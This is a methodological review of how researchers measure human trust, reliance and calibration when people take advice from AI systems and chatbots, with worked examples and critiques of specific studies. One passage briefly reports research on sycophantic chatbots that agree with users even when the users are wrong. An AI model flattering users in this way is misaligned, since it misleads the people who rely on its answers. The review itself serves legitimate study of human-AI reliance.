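It isn't clear how well people distinguish an AI's competence from its goodwill and honesty. In Lai and colleagues' survey, most of the statements about goodwill and honesty grouped with those about competence, and the researchers dropped them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), by contrast, kept competence separate and found that ratings of goodwill and honesty were almost perfectly correlated with each other (.966). People may infer that a capable chatbot also means well, but researchers can examine this only if they ask about both.

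Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked about trust in both a chatbot's morals and its performance. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered both kinds of trust but did not reduce its influence on users.

### When three statements are enough

McGrath and colleagues' short version has three statements, one each about confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. It suits studies that measure trust repeatedly, since stopping a conversation every few minutes for twelve ratings could change how people use the chatbot. It is also enough for comparing how much people trust two versions of a chatbot. It can't explain why people trust or distrust a chatbot, because it has no statements about distrust or intentions. McGrath and colleagues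 knew why trust fell in their experiments only because they had written the descriptions themselves.

A trust questionnaire of any length can't show that trust is justified. Two people may both average 6 out of 7 even though one uses a chatbot that is right about drug interactions 95% of the time and the other uses one that is right 60% of the time. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use generative AI, likewise says that a high or low trust score doesn't establish good judgement.

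Knowing the chatbot's accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can say which score out of 7 corresponds to 95% accuracy. The accurate chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' video made no mistakes and received an average trust score of 4.57. That score could reflect sensible caution after a few easy questions, or too little trust. To find out, researchers have to ask people how many answers they expect to be right, or observe which answers they follow.

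## Counting when people follow right and wrong advice

If researchers know the right answers, they can see whether people follow a system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers knew the answers because crowdworkers had made up the fake reviews.

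The experiment used a judge-advisor design in which each participant judged 16 reviews with an AI's predictions as advice. For a random half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its prediction. Participants earned a flat fee plus 12 cents for each right answer, and they got no feedback on the 16 reviews.

The AI was a simple text classifier, not a chatbot. It generally classified 86% of reviews correctly, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it misclassified half of those each person saw, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

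### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the advice matched the first answer, since these can't show reliance, and calculate two shares from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

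Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1.

Suppose a pharmacy student answers 100 yes/no questions, each about whether two drugs are safe to take together, then sees a chatbot's answers and gives her final ones.

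| Who is right at first | Questions | What the student does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | Keeps her answer | 45 |
| Only the student | 15 | Holds firm in 6, switches in 9 | 6 |
| Only the chatbot | 25 | Switches in 20, holds firm in 5 | 20 |
| Neither | 15 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. She ends up with 71 right answers, one more than the 70 she would have got by always following the chatbot. She would have got 60 alone, and 85 by always choosing correctly between its answer and her own.

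### What explanations changed

| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighted words reduced under-reliance without making people follow more wrong advice. The evidence for both claims is weak. The rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = .05). The fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = .54), but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The highlighted words may have made people follow right and wrong advice more often by similar amounts.

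People who saw only the AI's prediction switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where switching was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, and mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI predicted. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a high figure can come from stubbornness as well as good judgement, so it means little without the figure for relative AI reliance.

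The choice of reviews causes another problem. Someone who correctly guessed that the AI's usual accuracy was 86% would have had good reason to follow it, but would have scored badly on a set where half its predictions were wrong.

The explanations had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of their trust in the AI. Participants with higher trust followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, so trust was related to how much they followed the AI and not to how well they chose.

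A language model can write an explanation that argues for its answer, which may persuade people more than highlighted words do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were meant to be too hard for them. Participants judged whether an AI's answers, half of which were right, were correct. The accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

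| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning text produced the same 21-point gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. People did accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided version, but with 25 people per version, chance could account for much of the difference between the two versions.

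### Why agreement and switch rates mislead

A simpler measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. It can make reliance look heavier than it is, because some answers would match without the advice. The pharmacy student's agreement rate is 89%, but her answers would have matched the chatbot's on 60 questions even if she had never looked at its answers. These are the 45 questions that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong.

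The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only disagreements. The student switched in 29 of 40, or 72.5%. But the switch rate doesn't show how often the advice she followed was right. If she had followed all 15 pieces of wrong advice and 14 of the 25 pieces of right advice, her switch rate would have been the same, but she would have got only 59 answers right, fewer than on her own.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Eight studies reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates. They usually reported both, along with better measures. About half of the 22 judged reliance from final answers alone, counting every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, the student over-relied on the chatbot for 24 of the 30 questions it got wrong. But she had already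 made 15 of those mistakes herself, so the chatbot misled her on only nine.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that people have become better at using advice either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more advice. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes/no questions, and people can't tell when it is wrong. If they follow a share A of its advice, their expected accuracy is

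accuracy = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × (1 − A)

The second term is needed because rejecting wrong advice on a yes/no question gives the right answer. People who follow half of the advice will be right 50% of the time, and people who follow 90% of it will be right 66% of the time. A new interface that raised the share of advice people follow from 50% to 90% would therefore seem to have greatly improved their decisions, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

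Two interfaces can also produce the same gain in opposite ways. In one of Schoeffer and colleagues' hypothetical examples, both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one interface, people follow only 30% of the advice, and everything they follow is correct. With the other, they follow 90% of the advice and reject only correct advice. Reporting only accuracy would make the two interfaces look equally good.

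### Following too often and following the wrong advice

The student could have got questions wrong because she followed the chatbot too often or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the loss from each separately. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker that sees the same question, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses between the two answers. They then work out how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI as often as the person did.

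An ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer was right would follow the chatbot in 25 of the 40 disagreements and get 85 answers right. The student followed it in 29. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow it 29 times, it would accept all 25 pieces of right advice and four pieces of wrong advice, and get 81 right. This splits the student's loss of 14 answers into two parts:

- **Reliance loss**, from following the AI too often or too rarely: 85 − 81 = 4 answers.
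- **Discrimination loss**, from failing to tell good advice from bad: 81 − 71 = 10 answers.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the maximum number of correct answers that combining the two sets of answers could add. That maximum is 15 here, because the chatbot alone gets 70 right. The reliance loss is 27% of the maximum and the discrimination loss is 67%. A general warning to trust the chatbot less would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller problem. The student mainly needs help seeing which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

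A ceiling of 85 is realistic only if something in the question or the reply shows who is right. If the chatbot's mistakes look exactly like its correct answers, the student's best policy is to follow it whenever they disagree, since it is right in 25 of those 40 cases. She would then score 0 on Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance, even though she made the best decisions available to her. Guo and colleagues' framework wouldn't count this as a mistake, because its ideal decision-maker knows only how likely each answer is to be right. However, researchers have to estimate these probabilities from limited data, and Guo and colleagues can give only an upper and a lower limit for the ideal score.

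Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why the split is useful. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations didn't improve people's answers to law-school admission questions, and suspected that explanations made them over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions hurt it far more. In another experiment, also about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that people and AI do better together.

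### Applying the measures to a language model

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used relative-reliance measures to test three ways of changing GPT-4o's advice. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave each answer before reading GPT-4o's advice and again afterward. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time.

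One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted. The fourth group saw GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer. The results for the logic questions were:

| Version | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 |
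| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Final answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the hotel reviews. LSAT questions have five options, so a person and a chatbot can give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases.

Highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer each made people resist wrong advice significantly more often. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that change wasn't significant. They may simply have become more cautious about all advice.

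Only the reminder appeared to improve both figures, and neither improvement was clearly significant by itself (p = .2 and .05). Bo and colleagues base their conclusion on how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, a ratio that rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). But they made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance, and the reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars.

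The ratio can also rise when someone is too cautious. The pharmacy student's ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. If she grew suspicious and switched in only 5 of the 25 cases where the chatbot alone was right and 1 of the 15 where she alone was right, her ratio would rise to 3, but her right answers would fall from 71 to 64.

Across all versions, people's accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% after they saw GPT-4o's advice. It would have reached about 50% if they had always followed the advice, and 62% if they had always chosen correctly between GPT-4o's answer and their own.

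Bo and colleagues used weight on advice in the jar task, so to count cases of reliance, they had to decide how far towards the advice people had to move. The same people looked gullible or stubborn depending on this threshold. When any move of more than 1% of the way counted, people who saw ordinary advice had a relative AI reliance of 0.91 and a relative self-reliance of 0.15. When they had to move more than 99% of the way, the figures were 0.47 and 0.68.

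An average weight can also mislead. Many participants either kept their estimate or adopted GPT-4o's, so an average of 0.5 could describe a group in which few people went halfway. And when the first estimate is close to the advice, the formula divides by a very small number, which can produce extreme weights. For example, changing an estimate from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 would give a weight of −69. Bo and colleagues dropped weights above 5 or below −5.

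### Rejecting good advice

Researchers pay less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Yet in the hotel-review experiment, people who saw only the AI's prediction rejected about 70% of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Interventions that reduce over-reliance can also increase under-reliance, as an AI that played devil's advocate did in *Beyond Recommender* (2024).

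People may reject good advice because they think they know better. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. In the study, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overrated their own performance relied significantly less on the AI. Someone on warfarin who overrates his knowledge of medicines might dismiss a correct warning about ibuprofen.

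He and colleagues also tested a tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained why their own wrong answers were wrong. The tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves relied on it significantly less appropriately and gave significantly worse answers. He and colleagues suspect that these participants learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI.

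This doesn't prove that overrating oneself causes under-reliance. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to overrate themselves, and people who get nearly everything wrong can hardly underrate themselves, so the effect may partly come from low ability. The tutorial changed people's views of themselves, but it also taught them about the task and showed them that the AI makes mistakes. Either could have changed how much they relied on the AI. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell people only their own score and keep everything else the same.

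### How answering first changes reliance

Relative-reliance measures need the answer a participant gives before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed used designs that record it. But people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may be why their participants followed so little of the right advice. Bo and colleagues point out that asking people to answer first can itself reduce over-reliance. They also paid participants for both answers, so an unsure participant could switch just to have two chances at a bonus.

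Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before they saw an AI's prediction, while others saw it immediately. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI closer to the right number of times (a lower reliance loss), but were no better at choosing when to follow it (their discrimination loss was slightly higher). Studies that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on chatbots in everyday life, where they usually ask without answering first.

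Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating each participant's first answer instead of asking for it. Researchers would have other people answer the same questions without AI and use those answers to predict what each participant would have said. This wouldn't disturb participants, but the predictions would often be wrong about individuals. Some participants, like the man on warfarin, have no first answer to estimate. Researchers can only compare how often these participants accept right and wrong replies, as Palod and colleagues did.

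## Comparing believed accuracy with actual accuracy

People who don't know the answer to a question can still estimate how likely a chatbot's reply is to be right. Researchers can compare these estimates with how often the replies are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) also compared participants' estimates with the model's confidence. The 301 participants each judged answers to 40 questions.

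### Reading a model's confidence

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. They rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence. If the letters had probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, the model's confidence in A would be 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 0.5.

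Short-answer trivia questions have no fixed options, so the researchers measured confidence in two steps. GPT-4o mini answered each question, and they then asked it whether its answer was true or false. They used the probability it assigned to "true" relative to "false" as its confidence.

Participants never saw these numbers. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

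Steyvers and colleagues selected 350 of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 336 of 5,000 trivia questions, spread roughly evenly from low to high model confidence, because a random sample would have included few answers that deserved much doubt. This selection lowered the models' accuracy. GPT-4o mini got 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the selected ones, so a participant who correctly expected 85% would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. The hotel-review experiment had the same problem. The problem matters less for discrimination, because knowing a model's average accuracy doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

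The questions also had to be hard, because participants could have checked answers to easy ones against what they already knew, and their ratings would have been poor evidence of how they read the explanation. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a benchmark with questions up to professional level. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on it. Participants also answered these questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

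### Calibration error and AUC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence rating, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

AUC, the area under the curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings give 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

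Suppose a user rates 100 answers:

| Rating | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

She is overconfident by 0.3 on the first 60 answers and perfectly calibrated on the other 40, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

To find the AUC, we pair each of the 56 right answers with each of the 44 wrong ones, which makes 2,464 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 720 pairs (36 × 20), and the two are tied in 1,264. If ties count half, the AUC is (720 + 632) ÷ 2,464, or about 0.55. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero, which would reduce the AUC to 0.29 and make her look much worse than chance. People like round numbers, so ties are common, and researchers need to report how they counted them.

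A user can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If 56% of the answers were right, and she rated every right answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, her AUC would be 1 and her ECE 0.44. These ratings would be far more useful than a perfectly calibrated 0.56 for every answer, because she could tell from them exactly which answers to follow.

Both measures depend on people reporting what they believe, but Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat fee, which gave participants no financial reason to think hard about their ratings. Researchers could instead pay more for lower Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). Someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she reports 1.

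### The gap between models and users

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table also includes ratings from a second experiment, for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, users, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
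| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, users, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the default wording, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and they call the corresponding difference in calibration the calibration gap.

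Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of errors, so the small calibration gap for GPT-4o mini doesn't show that the model and its users erred in the same direction. The model tended to be underconfident. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, it scored 0.008 and its users scored 0.084.

All three models are now old, so these figures are history. The method still works for any model whose token probabilities researchers can read.

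### Wording and length

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Each version came in three lengths: a long explanation, a short one, and a single sentence with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

The 179 participants gave higher ratings to answers that sounded more certain and to answers with longer explanations. But the longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence.

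The results for wording are harder to interpret because the models had to explain why they were unsure, so the hesitant versions often contained weaker arguments as well as more cautious language. One expressed uncertainty about option A, which was correct, and then named D as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the benefits of matching were similar.

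Palod and colleagues also have some evidence on the effect of length. Their participants accepted 64.5% of answers when they saw the model's full reasoning text and 58.5% when they saw a summary. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Simulating an honest chatbot

Steyvers and colleagues assigned the chatbot's wording without regard to the model's confidence, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They simulated the match afterwards by selecting trials. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" trials only if the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" trials only if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" trials only if it was higher.

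They also chose these cut-offs to get good ECE and AUC values from the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for default explanations.

A real test could turn out differently, because participants read many confident explanations of doubtful answers and may have learned to discount the wording. If a chatbot hedged only when it had reason to, they might pay more attention to "I am not sure", or they might get tired of reading it.

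Matching narrowed both gaps but didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. They got better at telling when the model was likely to be wrong, but they rarely knew the right answer themselves, and the experiment only let them guess. The man on warfarin, in contrast, could call a pharmacist if a chatbot told him it wasn't sure about ibuprofen. To find out whether better calibration improves decisions, researchers need to let participants check an answer or decline to use it.

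### Whether newer models know when they are right

Chatbots can express uncertainty honestly only if some measure of their confidence tracks their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to rate the confidence that 15 models stated on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and two models scored better than the human tester.

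Stated confidence and token probabilities can also measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would decline to answer than of whether they were right. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Models also tend to assign more confidence to an answer when the prompt presents it as their own, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Researchers who ask a model whether an answer is true should therefore present the answer as the user's.

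Explanations can be more helpful than they were in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its predictions, 47.0% when they saw its probabilities and 72.5% when they saw a language model's explanations. LSAT questions contain the information needed to answer them, so readers can check an argument against the text. Checking an explanation about drug interactions requires some prior knowledge of pharmacology.

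### Showing which part of an answer is uncertain

A chatbot's confidence may be high for the claim that warfarin thins the blood but low for a dose, and a single score for the whole answer hides this difference. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

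| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading made people agree with the AI significantly more often, whereas Bo and colleagues' highlighting had made people resist wrong advice. When an answer was mostly unshaded, readers may have taken the missing colour as a sign that the answer was right. The step-by-step scores reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. None of the versions significantly changed accuracy.

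The versions differed in visual design and in the source of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, and the other two from the model's own statements. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, but they can't attribute the differences in results to detail alone. Uncertainty scores can't help users find errors if they are no higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so a study like this should report the AUC of the scores themselves.

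### Chatbots that decline to answer

A chatbot can also withhold answers when its confidence is low. Suppose it is right on 54 of 60 high-confidence questions and 20 of 40 low-confidence ones. If it declines the low-confidence questions, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 74% to 90%, and a user who still expects 74% now underestimates it.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing before they saw any advice from the AI. One group always got advice. The other group learned that the AI advised only when its input would be beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available". Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

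Among the 30% or so who rated their financial skills highest, those whose AI had abstained accepted 53.3% of this later advice, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI had always given advice. The rest accepted 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that wasn't significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention spares confident users the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgment.

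The control group allows another explanation. Each decision had two good options, and where the other AI abstained, the control group's AI twice recommended the alternative good option. Confident users may have become less receptive after the AI disagreed with choices that were already good. The experiment also can't show whether abstention helps users tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was sound. The AI abstained at random, so users were mistaken if they trusted the remaining advice more because they thought the AI had selected it.

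### Telling users about a model's limits

Developers can also warn users in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied this with an image classifier for skin cancer, not a chatbot. They gave each of 418 people in the UK one of five introductions, then asked them to rate 15 of the classifier's predictions. Only one introduction reliably affected the calibration of these ratings. It showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could greatly change the prediction.

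A warning that lowers every rating by the same amount makes overconfident users better calibrated but leaves their AUC unchanged, so studies of warnings need to report both calibration and AUC. Participants' calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses. The effects of learning from feedback and of being told an accuracy figure need to be tested in separate experiments.

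### What one answer suggests about other tasks

So far, people have judged answers in front of them. But they also decide what to ask a chatbot next, based on what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people draw these inferences the human generalization function. They measured it in three steps:

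1. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly.
2. The participant saw a model's answer to a different question.
3. The participant estimated the first probability again.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first, so they used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. A small language model trained on the results predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

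These inferences can make a better model worse in practice. Suppose one chatbot can do only arithmetic. A user who realises this asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A second chatbot can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. The user assumes it can do all mathematics and asks it 100 arithmetic questions and 50 questions on each type of calculus. Only 75% of the answers are right, although the second chatbot can do everything the first can.

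Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. If b is the user's belief that an answer will be right, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α × (1 − b). The weight α depends on t, how sure the user must be before using the model:

α = t ÷ (1 − t)

GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user who needs to be 50% sure (α = 1), but the worst (0.379) for one who needs to be 99% sure (α = 99). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the best score at 99% was only 0.392, the chatbots are old, and the beliefs were the small model's predictions, not ratings from people who had used these chatbots.

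*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. The study used school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them (ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5). For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants' estimates of the chance of a correct answer fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a human. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

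Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with a real parenting chatbot. They showed 905 current or expectant parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable mistakes.

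However, people may not always penalize an AI more for mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to draw diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. More errors reduced use, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce it significantly more than errors on hard ones. This study measured use, so participants may have thought less of the AI after mistakes on easy diagrams but still found it worth using.

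Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions of a model's answers without making those predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how models would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

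People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over when they switch tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher someone estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh, but some carry-over is reasonable if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Because the experiment used preset accuracy levels, it can't show how strongly real chatbots' abilities are related across tasks, and so whether 3 to 4 points is too much.

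## Changing what users are told about the same chatbot

People also form beliefs about a chatbot from what they hear about it, for example in advertisements or news reports. To isolate the effect of such beliefs, researchers give everyone the same system and vary only its description. Because the system's competence is the same in every group, it can't explain differences between them. Logg and colleagues used this method when they told some people that a number came from an algorithm and others that the same number came from a person. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because users talk to them before deciding what to believe.

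### One model with two nationalities

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether Americans resist arguments from a chatbot they think is Chinese. They recruited a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed data from 403 people. Some read about DiscoveryAI, a model from a new American company, and others read about ZhengheAI, a model from a new Chinese company. The descriptions were identical apart from the name and nationality, and both chatbots were really GPT-4o.

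Participants rated their agreement with a statement about government surveillance or social media from 0 to 100. They then read the description, rated their trust in the chatbot and debated the statement with it for three rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had instructions to argue against their view. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side. The label made no significant difference to this shift (p = .30). Participants trusted the chatbot's goodwill and integrity less under the Chinese label, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings of competence were almost identical (p = .98).

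The transcripts showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 rated how far each of the participants' 1,209 messages agreed with the statement, without access to the label the writer had seen. Participants' positions moved towards the chatbot's at about the same rate under both labels, and only 10 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

Liu and colleagues conclude that disclosing where a chatbot comes from may offer weak protection against foreign influence. The origin label didn't change how competent people thought the chatbot was, so the results can't show whether people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is incompetent.

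### What a null result needs

A non-significant difference can mean that a label has no effect or that the study failed to detect one. To rule out the second explanation, researchers first have to show that participants took in the label. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country at the end, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ. Judging by the message counts, 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one. If everyone had an even chance of either label, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. People may have forgotten the American label more often, which would leave that group with more attentive members. Analyzing everyone assigned to each label would avoid this problem.

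The outcome also has to be able to change. Ratings did change in this study, but every participant debated the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how much ratings would have changed without a debate. Some people who chose an extreme rating the first time would probably have chosen a milder one the second time anyway.

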